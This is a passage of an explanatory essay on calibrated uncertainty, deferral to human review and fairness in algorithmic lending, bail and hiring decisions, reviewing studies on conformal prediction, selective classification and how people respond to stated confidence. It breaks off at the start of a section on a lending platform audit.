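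The 90% is easy to misread because it is an average over everybody. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants get a list with one outcome and 400 get a list with both. A list with both outcomes can't be wrong, so if 100 lists are wrong, they all belong to the 600 people the model seemed sure about, whose error rate is then 17%, not 10%. Angelopoulos describes a version that instead limits the error rate among the cases a model chooses to answer. In his test on image classification, the model's accuracy on those cases was slightly above the 90% target.

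The average can also hide a difference between groups. If 900 applicants belong to a majority whose lists are right 92% of the time, the lists of the other 100 need to be right only 72% of the time for the total to reach 90%. Running the three steps separately for each group guarantees 90% in every group. However, the lender then again needs enough records and the applicants' race or sex. Even then, some groups may get undecided lists more often than others.

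The guarantee also averages over the samples of past borrowers the lender might have drawn. With an unlucky sample, the lists could be right less than 90% of the time for as long as the lender uses them. Stricter methods keep the chance of such a sample below a chosen level, and in Angelopoulos's experiments this made them more cautious. No version of the guarantee covers a particular applicant, so a person whose list contains only "default" knows that the procedure is right for most people, but not whether it is right about them.

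## Who is affected when uncertain cases are deferred

A lender whose system lists both "repay" and "default" for an applicant still has to make a decision. The usual proposal is deferral, in which the system decides the cases where its confidence reaches a set cut-off and passes the rest to a person. Two figures describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides alone, and selective accuracy is the share of those decisions that are right:

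coverage = P(confidence ≥ cut-off)

selective accuracy = P(right | confidence ≥ cut-off)

Raising the confidence cut-off lowers coverage and usually raises selective accuracy, but the benefit can go mostly to one group. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in each of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 15 of the errors fall below the cut-off, but in group B only 5 do, because the model is overconfident about that group. Deferring the cases below the cut-off therefore leaves 5 of the model's errors in group A and 15 in group B.

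| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Errors among those cases | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Cases decided automatically | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Errors that nobody reviews | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Selective accuracy | 92% | 81% | 86% |

Deferral raises the combined accuracy for both groups from 80% to 86%, but group B's accuracy hardly changes, and group B is left with three times as many unreviewed errors as group A. Selecting 20 members of group B for review by the model's confidence catches five errors, only one more than random selection would catch on average.

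Calibration within each group would prevent this. If the cut-off is 80% and the model is calibrated for both groups, at least 80% of its automatic decisions will be right in each. The share of cases decided automatically can still differ greatly between groups. When thin records leave a whole group with scores near the average, the system may defer almost everyone in it. A group can therefore lose out if an overconfident model sends too few of its cases for review, or if a well-calibrated model sends so many that the group's members wait longer than everyone else.

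### When confidence misleads about one group

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) documented errors in the cases that models did not defer for review. The models predate today's language models and were tested on five datasets: photos of faces, photos of birds, chest X-rays, online comments and pairs of sentences. On all five, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose as the models deferred more. The group with the lowest accuracy gained much less, and on the face photos its accuracy fell. On the sentence pairs, deferring half of all cases raised the lowest group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-lowest group's rose from 77% to 95%.

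The explanation uses a quantity called the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if its answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Confidence is measured on a scale where 0 means the model is 50% sure. A confidence cut-off of 1 defers every case with a margin between −1 and 1, leaving the confident right answers above 1 and the confident wrong ones below −1. The table shows what happens to three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

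| | Average margin 1 | Average margin 0.25 | Average margin −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without deferral | 84% | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy among decided cases | 96% | 68% | 32% |
| Coverage | 52% | 33% | 33% |

Accuracy rises by 12 points in the first group and 8 in the second, so the gap between them widens. In the third group, most of the confident answers are wrong, and deferring the doubtful ones lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, raising the confidence cut-off improves accuracy in any group whose accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it in any group that starts below.

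The disparities shrank when the groups started with similar accuracy. The researchers retrained the models to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst. Deferral then helped that group steadily, although small gaps remained in the bird and X-ray data. This training requires knowing each person's group. Similar accuracy isn't enough by itself, since groups A and B above both start at 80%. The retrained models also had similar margins across groups, which probably explains the smaller disparities.

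These results don't transfer directly to loans or bail. Jones and colleagues defined each group partly by the right answer, such as patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other device. Grouping people by outcome makes even a perfectly calibrated model look wrong about some groups. The study is therefore better evidence of how deferral can go wrong than of how large the gaps would be in lending.

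### When correct answers go to a person

Later tests on language models and decision models have found the other problem, in which the system defers cases from some groups too often. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, through an interface that returns probabilities, and two decision models from Microsoft and Perplexity. Each system received 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and had to choose the user's intent from 59 options. An application would act on any answer with a probability of at least 0.9 and pass the rest to a person.

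Luna correctly classified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. Only the English request would have passed the cut-off for an automatic reply. Across all requests, Luna's coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Even among requests that a system classified correctly in both English and the other language, the English version passed the cut-off more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points across the three systems.

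The share of people who wait although the system had the right answer is

accuracy − coverage × selective accuracy.

For Luna, this is 22% in English (78% − 59% × 94.9%) and 32% in Swahili. On each of the three systems, at most 8.2% of the automatic answers in any language were wrong.

A calibration check would not have revealed Luna's lower coverage in languages other than English. Coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English, but expected calibration error (ECE) differed from the English figure by at most 1.8 points.

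Setting a separate cut-off for each language didn't close the gap either. When Yao and colleagues chose cut-offs that allowed 5% of automatic answers in each language to be wrong, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own method has the same limit. The method holds every group to the same maximum error rate, so a group with more errors to begin with will get fewer automatic answers. Whoever runs the system then has to choose between equal error rates and equal coverage.

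Better confidence estimates would help only partly. In Grimbly's tests, confidence scores that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have raised the share of African-language questions that models could answer at their English error rate from 7.6% to 50.8%. The rest of the shortfall came from wrong answers, which no confidence measure can fix. In tests by Yao and colleagues, translating requests into English first raised accuracy and cut the gap at the 0.9 cut-off to about one point, but English still led by 7 to 14 points when every language had the same error limit.

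The same model can defer too much on one task and too little on another. When Luna judged whether one sentence followed from another, up to 29% of the answers that passed the cut-off were wrong, with the highest error rate in Urdu. An employer that had tested the model only on simple requests would not expect so many errors.

Coverage also depends on how the system measures confidence. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) used the same bird photos as Jones and colleagues to test models that match images to text. Coverage differences between groups were 2.5 to 5.5 times as large when confidence was measured by the gap between the top two scores as when it was measured by the top score alone, but using the top score alone led to more errors overall. Irrelevant details can also change confidence. Testoni and Calixto found shifts in confidence after adding a patient's sexual orientation,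 and they warn that these shifts could make a deferral rule miss errors or defer too many cases.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

All of this assumes that the person at the other end does better than the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method called learning to defer, which takes the reviewer's errors into account. It trains the system to minimise

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × reviewer's loss],

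where s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it decides. An ordinary deferral rule replaces the reviewer's loss with a fixed cost, as if the reviewer were equally reliable about everyone.

Suppose a court can send half of its cases to a judge, and younger and older defendants are equally numerous.

| | Younger defendants | Older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 70% | 75% |
| Judge is right | 60% | 85% |

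A rule based on the model's confidence sends the younger defendants to the judge, because the model's confidence is lower for them. Overall accuracy is then 67.5%, compared with 72.5% when the model decides every case and 77.5% when the older defendants go to the judge instead.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS records and health insurance data, with simulated reviewers. In one COMPAS test, they reversed 30% of the reviewer's predictions for younger defendants to make it unreliable for that group. The system learned to defer fewer of those cases, and the best combination of system and reviewer was more accurate than either alone. With a strongly biased reviewer, the system deferred cases from the two racial groups at different rates to offset the bias.

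The simulated reviewers were models fitted to the same records, but they were also given whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence. No judge has that information when deciding a case. It gave the simulated reviewers an error rate of 24%, compared with 29% for the model. Learning to defer also needs a record of how reviewers decided and what happened afterwards, and courts have no such outcomes for the people their judges detained. Learning to defer is a sound idea, but these experiments are weak evidence that it would work in a courtroom.

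#### Unequal help from conformal lists

The model may also help a reviewer more with some groups than with others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this on 600 paid volunteers. Some had to identify a person's occupation from a photo, some had to identify it from a short biography, and others had to recognise the emotion in a recorded voice. A quarter of the volunteers worked alone. The rest saw a list of likely answers, which was produced by an older classifier and meant to include the right answer 90% of the time.

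The table shows how much the lists raised the odds of a correct answer (right answers per wrong answer) compared with working alone. The ordinary lists reached 90% overall, while the others aimed for 90% in each group.

| | Ordinary lists | Lists with 90% in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies of women | +46% | +91% |
| Biographies of men | +63% | +44% |
| Photos of younger people | +34% | +37% |
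| Photos of older people | +8% | −9% |
| Recordings of women | +34% | +43% |
| Recordings of men | +36% | +12% |

Guaranteeing that the lists include the right option 90% of the time for each group widened the gap in all three tasks, although this is a common recommendation for making conformal prediction fair. This is probably because lists for groups the model is less accurate about must contain more options to include the right one often enough, and longer lists help the reader less. On the photos, the largest difference in average list length between age groups grew from 0.75 options to 3.16.

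Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend giving each group lists of similar length. One of their own results doesn't support this, because a third method produced lists of almost equal length for men's and women's biographies, but the odds rose by 91% for women and 42% for men. Several of the figures for single groups, including both for older people, were not statistically significant. The results point in the same direction across three tasks, which is more convincing than the result of any one task.

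A loan officer who sees "repay or default" more often for one group has to judge more of its members without help.

### What deferral costs the person deferred

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that deferral could send credit applicants from groups with little credit data to manual review more often, where they would wait longer and depend more on which loan officer read the file. Two equally creditworthy people could go through different processes because the lender had less data on one applicant's group. The argument is based on hypothetical cases, and measurements are scarce. Yao and colleagues say that their study counts deferrals but not waiting times or outcomes.

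The harm from a delay depends on what the person is waiting for. A borrower whose loan arrives a week late may lose a house or may only be inconvenienced. A defendant who waits in jail for a judge to review a bail decision loses those days even if the judge then orders release. A job applicant may miss out on the job because the employer can fill it before anyone reviews the deferred applications.

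In hiring, an application that the model defers instead of rejecting can also end up rejected because nobody has time to read it. Suppose an employer gets 500 applications from each of two groups. The model defers 100 from the first group and 300 from the second, and the recruiter has time to open only 100 of these 400 files. If she picks them at random, about 75 applications from the first group and 225 from the second stay unopened, or 15% of one group and 45% of the other.

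Developers don't always plan for what happens to deferred cases. Tang and Zheng reviewed early studies of decision models, many of which used a model to replace one step in a larger process. Only one of these reported where its low-confidence cases went.

#### Doubt as a reason to refuse

A lender can save the cost of review by refusing everyone it is unsure about. For example, it might estimate a 60% chance of repayment for each of 1,000 applicants with thin records. The lender earns $300 on each loan that is repaid and loses $700 on each default, so it breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment. If it asked for bank statements, it could separate 500 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying from 500 with a 30% chance.

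| Policy | Approved | Refused, but would have repaid | Lender's profit before review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 600 | $0 |
| Approve everyone | 1,000 | 0 | −$100,000 |
| Ask for bank statements, then decide | 500 | 150 | $100,000 |

If the lender refuses everyone, it is no worse off than if it had received no applications. The 600 people who would have repaid bear the harm of its poor data, because they are denied loans. Approving everyone would shift much of that harm to the lender, though the 400 people who default would suffer too.

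Reviewing uncertain applications is better for both the lender and the applicants if it costs less than $100 per application. Above that, the lender does better by refusing them, however much the applicants would have gained from a review. Small loans earn less, so review is least likely to be profitable for the lender when people apply to borrow the smallest amounts. Refusing applicants also keeps the group's credit records sparse.

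### When review protects people

The case for human review is strongest for the people whom deferral affects most. If a model has little data on a group, its automatic decisions about that group may be poor, whereas a human reviewer can ask for documents or notice a fact that the model didn't use. In the first example, group B would have been better off if the system had deferred more of the group's cases. Sargeant and colleagues accept that delay for human review isn't always bad, and point out that human decisions are the default in criminal justice, so the use of an algorithm needs justifying.

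A mathematical argument also supports deferring some cases. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a system required to decide every case can't always meet certain fairness conditions, such as equal false positive and false negative rates. Letting the system withhold some decisions makes these conditions easier to meet. The paper's own method tries to do so without penalising small groups. It withholds a prediction only when there is enough evidence against both answers, so a lack of data isn't by itself a reason to defer.

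Whether a reviewer does better than the model depends partly on the source of the uncertainty. If a 60% score reflects missing bank statements, a loan officer can ask for them. If it reflects something that can't be known yet, such as whether the borrower will fall ill next year, the officer can't predict it any better than the model can. Review then delays the decision and replaces the model's prediction with the officer's, which may be less consistent.

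The effect of deferring a case also depends on the reviewer. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most people who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance or favoured groups that were already better off. A small minority did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them in advance. Sargeant and colleagues would rather show the reviewer an uncertain prediction with a warning than hide it, because it still contains some information. Whether that helps depends on how reviewers respond to the warning.

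The benefit of a better reviewer may not justify the delay. Suppose a court's model is unsure about 100 defendants, all of whom could safely go home. If the court followed the model, it would detain 20 of them for 60 days each, a total of 1,200 days. A judge would detain only 10, but all 100 would spend five days in jail waiting for the hearing.

| | Days in jail if defendants wait there | Days in jail if they wait at home |
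|---|---|---|
| Judge wrongly detains 10 | 1,100 | 600 |
| Judge wrongly detains 15 | 1,400 | 900 |

Review by the more accurate judge saves the defendants 100 days in total, even if they wait in jail. Review by the less accurate judge adds 200 days if they wait in jail, even though that judge still makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the defendants can wait at home, review by either judge is better for them. A court that can't offer quick hearings could therefore help these defendants more by letting them wait at home than by adjusting the model's cut-off.

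## Experiments on how people use stated uncertainty

Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead to unfair decisions if a judge reads a 30% risk of rearrest as "dangerous", or takes it more seriously for some defendants than for others. Two groups of experiments have tested how people respond to such numbers. In the newer group, people judge language models' answers, usually to factual questions. In the older group, they judge defendants and borrowers using statistical scores, most of which were shown as a single number or a risk band with no statement of uncertainty. Neither group includes a judge or loan officer reading a language model's calibrated estimate about a person, so conclusions about that case have to combine evidence from both.

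### How much of a model's doubt reaches the reader

A model's answer probabilities can show that an answer is doubtful even when its text sounds sure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers recognize this doubt, with 301 people in the United States. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the answer probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia.

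Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The models got only 50% to 63% of these right because the researchers had picked questions from across the models' range of confidence. Readers might have overestimated the models less on an ordinary set. But a mix of easy and hard questions should make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, so the selection doesn't explain the readers' low AUCs.

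The other 179 people read explanations that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation expressed more certainty, but also when it was longer. They were no better at spotting wrong answers with the long explanations than with the briefest (the AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.57). A loan officer could similarly trust a poor estimate more because it came with a long explanation.

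Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the stated uncertainty matched the model's probability for its answer. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This only simulates the effect of matched wording, because nobody read a full set of matched explanations. The readers' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. A loan officer who learns that an estimate is doubtful also lacks the knowledge to replace it, unless she can get more information about the applicant.

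### Doubt that makes people check

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to expressions of doubt by giving 404 participants eight yes/no medical questions and letting them search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from an invented search engine, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. Two groups saw expressions of doubt on half of the answers.

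| | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the system's answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Saw answers with no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Saw some answers with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Saw some answers with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people's accuracy rose by nearly nine percentage points. Impersonal expressions of doubt had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Even with first-person doubt, people did no better than those who never saw the system, most of whom searched the internet themselves.

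The researchers had added the doubts at random, so the wording did not indicate which answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, participants were about as accurate on answers with doubt (75.7%) as on answers without it (73.6%). The doubts therefore seem to have made people more careful in general, which helped because the system was wrong half the time. With a system that was usually right, random doubts could lead people to reject correct answers.

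Stated doubt led more people to check for themselves. In the first-person group, 34.1% reported doing their own internet search after a doubtful answer, compared with 23.0% after a confident one. This supports stating doubt in the files where a check would help, and telling the reader what to check.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Later work tested the effect of showing people a model's stated confidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 1,161 people to answer ten yes/no questions that required reasoning from facts, and to state the chance that each answer was right. Some people then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and others also saw the model's stated confidence. Everyone could revise their answers. The table shows the averages before and after revision.

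| | No help | Model's answer | Answer and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64.8% → 65.2% | 63.0% → 69.0% | 62.4% → 69.9% |
| Confidence | 68.1% → 69.2% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 68.5% → 84.5% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 3.3 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 8.7 | 6.1 → 14.6 |

Help from the model made people more accurate, but it more than doubled their overconfidence. Also showing them the model's stated confidence raised their overconfidence further without significantly improving their accuracy. On a larger set of these questions, GPT-4o stated 94% confidence on average and was right 63% of the time. The experiment therefore shows the harm of showing people miscalibrated confidence figures, and calibrated ones might have helped.

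The worst results came when the person was unsure and the model's confidence was 90% or lower. The models were right only about half the time on those questions. Seeing their answers raised people's overconfidence by roughly 20 points, while accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Many of the cases a deferral rule sends to a reviewer would be like this, so it may be better for the reviewer to see the file before the model's answer.

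### The same score for two defendants

The experiments with statistical scores come closer to court decisions. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) showed short profiles of real defendants to 554 people recruited online. Each person estimated the chance that each of 25 defendants would be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Some also saw a statistical score that was well calibrated and about as good at ranking defendants as the scores American courts use.

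Participants predicted better with the score than without it, but they would have done better still by copying it. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 without the score and 0.214 with it, while the score alone achieved 0.193. Participants who were more confident in their predictions tended to do worse. Participants also could not tell how accurate the score had been on the defendants they saw.

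To measure how strongly the score pulled people's estimates, Green and Chen used

influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where c is the average estimate from people who didn't see the score, t is the average from people who did, and r is the score. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. If people would have estimated 30% by themselves and the score was 40%, their estimate would rise to about 37% for a black defendant and 35% for a white one.

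Green and Chen describe this as a 25.9% stronger influence, but the difference in points is small. On average, a higher score raised estimates by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant. Even so, small shifts can change decisions for people near a cut-off. Participants also gave estimates above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white ones. Much of this second gap seems to come from counting criminal records twice. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with long records, which the score already included, and black defendants had more prior arrests on average.

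#### What reduced the gap

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several alternatives to simply showing people a score, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging borrowers. The best was to have people make their own estimate before they saw the score, and then let them revise it. Compared with simply showing the score, this cut the racial gap in the score's influence from 0.38 to 0.07 and made predictions more accurate for both bail and loans. The loan records didn't include race, so the researchers could measure the gap only for bail.

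Telling people which facts had raised or lowered the score did not make their predictions more accurate. Telling them the actual outcome after each prediction made their predictions less accurate than showing the score alone. After seeing the first outcome, people predicted a 0% risk 1.8 times as often for defendants and 2.8 times as often for borrowers. Many seem to have concluded from that outcome that they should answer with near certainty, treating irreducible uncertainty as an error they could correct by being more decisive.

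#### Better predictions, different decisions

Seeing a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk, even when they read the score accurately. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) separated this effect from the scores' effect on the accuracy of people's predictions. Their 2,140 participants made simulated decisions about bail and government home-improvement loans. The scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but people who saw a defendant's score also reacted more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A stronger reaction to risk can widen this disparity even if people treat equal risks equally, because the groups' average risks differ.

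In the loan decisions, people who saw a score became more cautious at every level of risk, so they granted 8.3% less aid. A lender that tested only whether a score improved its officers' predictions would miss this change. The statement of risk also needs to include a reminder of the decision's purpose, such as balancing defaults against support for people with low incomes.

All of these participants were lay people, and judges may behave differently. Green and Chen cite an experiment with 340 judges in which seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a wealthy one in simulated sentencing decisions. Training and experience therefore don't seem to prevent unequal responses.

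### Words, percentages, frequencies, ranges and bands

Small changes in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for different opening phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases could be due to chance.

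The 52% also shows that people can split almost evenly over the same phrase. They may have attached different probabilities to it, or needed different probabilities before they would rely on an answer. After "most likely", 84% relied on the answer. These results suggest that defining "likely" as 60–70% won't make two judges act on the word in the same way, although they don't directly measure the probability that people attach to "likely".

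A percentage is precise, and a lender can check it against outcomes. But Kim and colleagues note that people often misunderstand uncertainty expressed in numbers and tend to prefer words. They cite a study in which showing people a system's numerical confidence helped them with text classification and question answering, whereas Sun and colleagues found that showing it did not significantly improve accuracy. The quality of the numbers may help explain the difference.

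One reason to write "30 of 100 people with this record" instead of "30%" is that the writer has to say which people the number describes. The experimental support for using frequencies is indirect. Kim and colleagues cite a study of house valuation in which people slowed down and thought more analytically when they used dot plots, which show a forecast as a set of equally likely dots. The result may not carry over to a yes/no outcome such as default, because a house price is a quantity.

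A range such as "between 10% and 30%" can show how little evidence supports an estimate. But according to Kim and colleagues, even experts often misread numbers and charts of uncertainty. Ranges could also be unfair to people with thin records, whose ranges are wider. If a cautious lender acts on the top of the range, it will treat these people as riskier than others with the same central estimate. These experiments did not test this, but a lender could check for it in its own decisions.

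Risk bands are common in courts and hide the most information. The Minneapolis Fed reproduces a score that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, which rated defendants "low" at 0 to 5 points, "moderate" at 6 to 13 and "high" at 14 to 24. A defendant with 6 points got the same label as one with 13, but a different label from one with 5. The Intercept (2020) describes a Kentucky man of 29 with a record of theft and drug charges but no violence. He was rated "moderate", partly because he had no official local address, and the judge set bail at $15,000. From the label alone, the judge couldn't tell whether the concern was a missed court date or a new crime, or how likely either was.

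Judges may also interpret the same risk band differently depending on the defendant's race. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports a 2019 study in which judges more often ignored recommendations to release "moderate" defendants when the defendants were black. For white defendants, the judges took "moderate" to mean low risk.

Giving a percentage with the matching frequency seems best, because a lender can check the percentage and the frequency specifies the comparison group. This recommendation is based more on argument than on experiments.

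### A statement for one loan file

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a three-year loan of $12,000. She earns $41,000 and has never missed a payment, but she moved to the country recently and has only 14 months of credit history. A bad statement about her might read:

> Moderate risk. I'm fairly confident (82%) that this applicant is likely to repay, although her limited credit history creates some uncertainty.

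It isn't clear what the 82% refers to. The statement has no time period or comparison group, and the loan officer wouldn't know what to do about "some uncertainty". The table shows a better statement for the same invented file, with the kind of support for each part.

| Part | What the statement would say | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and period | The chance of default within 24 months is 18%. | Argument |
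| Comparison group | This means about 18 of every 100 people with similar income, debts and credit history. | Mostly argument, with indirect support from the dot plots |
| Base rate | Of all the bank's personal-loan borrowers, 12 of every 100 default within 24 months. | Argument |
| Check on people like her | Of 240 past borrowers with short credit histories and scores near 18%, 53 defaulted (22%, with a margin of error from 17% to 27%). Refused applicants are not in these records. | Argument, plus experiments showing that miscalibrated confidence misleads readers |
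| Missing information | The file has no bank statements. | Argument, plus experiments in which doubt led people to search for more information |
| What would change the estimate | Six months of steady balances would lower it to about 10%. Repeated overdrafts would raise it to about 30%. | Argument |

From the base rate, the officer can see that this applicant is somewhat riskier than the bank's usual borrower, which the word "moderate" doesn't show. The check shows that the score may be slightly too low for people with short histories, though 240 borrowers are too few to be sure. Without the note about refused applicants, the officer might assume that the check covered everyone who applies.

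The last row must be consistent with the first. If 60% of similar applicants have steady balances and the other 40% have repeated overdrafts, the average risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. If every possible bank statement would lower the estimate, 18% would already be too high. The row also shows whether asking for the statements is worthwhile, since a lender that approves anyone below 20% would change its decision if it found repeated overdrafts.

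The statement leaves out the model's reasons. In Green and Chen's experiments, explaining the score didn't improve accuracy. Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated reasons didn't reliably explain its predictions about parole. An applicant may still have a right to reasons, but the bank would have to check that the reasons it gave were the real ones.

The better statement is several times longer than the bad one, and in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more trusting. The bank should therefore keep each part to a sentence or two and put the check next to the estimate. It should also have the officer write down her own estimate first. Of these steps, that one has the strongest experimental support. None of these experiments tested the whole statement, so the bank would need to try it on its own officers.

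A language model could write the statement, but ordinary software should supply the figures. In Komarla's *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), software calculated the statistics for reports on racial bias in sentencing, and GPT-5-mini turned them into text. On a scale from 0 to 1, human evaluators gave 30 reports an average of 0.80 for explaining margins of error, but only 0.61 for explaining whether the samples were large and balanced enough. The same weakness in the loan statement would affect the check on people like the applicant, who belongs to a small group.

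### Ignoring the score or hiding behind it

A clear statement of uncertainty has no effect if the reader ignores it. Kentucky made pretrial risk scores mandatory in 2011. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants then rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

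The problem may be worse for warnings about a score's limits. Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires such warnings with COMPAS scores, but Green and Chen point out that courts must then judge the quality of predictions, which participants in their experiments couldn't do reliably. Participants also rarely relied more on the score when it was more accurate.

However, ignoring a score isn't always a mistake. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, a statistical score that rates a defendant's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime on six-level scales, and gives a yes/no flag for violent crime. When judges decided without seeing the score, the judge and the score both favoured release without cash bail in 54.1% of cases. In another 20.7%, the judge released the defendant without cash bail although the score's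 recommendation was harsher. Judges who saw the recommendations still often disagreed with them, and the recommendations again tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions. Some of these judges may have known something relevant that the score left out.

A different objection is that officials use scores to protect themselves from blame. Albright tested this with Kentucky's bail records in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A policy change added a recommendation for lenient bail to cases with low and moderate risk scores, but not to high-risk cases. The new recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, although they should have had no effect if judges used the system only to predict behaviour. Albright argues that judges face less blame for a crime committed by a released defendant when the official recommendation was to release.

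In Kentucky this cover helped defendants, but not equally. Albright reported in earlier slides that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white ones with the same score. The 2019 study of "moderate" ratings may be an early version of this work, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* describes research by Sino Esthappan, a graduate student who interviewed judges about bail algorithms. Interviews can show that judges use scores this way, but not how often.

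Statements of uncertainty could provide the same kind of cover. A lender that attached "this estimate is uncertain" to every file could cite the uncertainty when it refused an applicant and the estimate when it approved one. A specific statement, such as a note that bank statements are missing, makes this harder because an auditor can check whether the officer requested them. A lender or court could also record the official's own estimate, the model's estimate and the final decision in every case. An auditor could then see whether officials departed from the same model estimate more often for one group than for another.

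Leaving out the recommendation would make officials take more responsibility for the decision, but it might also lead judges to detain more people. Albright's results suggest that some Kentucky defendants got lenient bail only because a recommendation protected the judge from blame.

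## Systems in use and what the law makes them disclose

Outsiders rarely get to examine the scores that a lender, a prison system or an employer uses. Three well-documented recent cases show what happens to people when a system in daily use is wrong or uncertain about them. All three involve statistical scores, not language models, so they can't show how often a language model's probabilities are wrong.

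### A lender without loan officers

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited a large American platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement. They had repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and every input to the platform's risk model. The platform couldn't ask borrowers about race, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

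The researchers began with profits rather than default rates because a riskier group will default more often even if the lender judges every borrower correctly. But if the lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, it should earn about the same return from every group. A lower return from one group suggests its members paid too little for their risk, and a higher return suggests they paid too much.

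The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

To find out why, Coots and colleagues needed to compare the platform's risk scores with actual defaults. The platform withheld the scores, so they fitted their own model to the same facts, leaving out race and sex as the platform does. Their model was well calibrated for men and for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

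A reconstruction may differ from the original, so the researchers also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. If the rate reflects the platform's estimate of risk, these borrowers should default equally often. But among borrowers paying the same interest, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than White ones. This is good evidence that the platform's real scores have the same errors as the reconstruction. A regulator could repeat this check on most lenders, because the check requires only interest rates, defaults and an estimate of each borrower's group.

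Two other explanations fit the data less well. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer groups, but the platform's target returns for Black and male borrowers were among its highest. Some groups might also be quicker to turn down expensive offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers simulated every approved applicant taking the loan they first asked for.

#### An error that lowers the price

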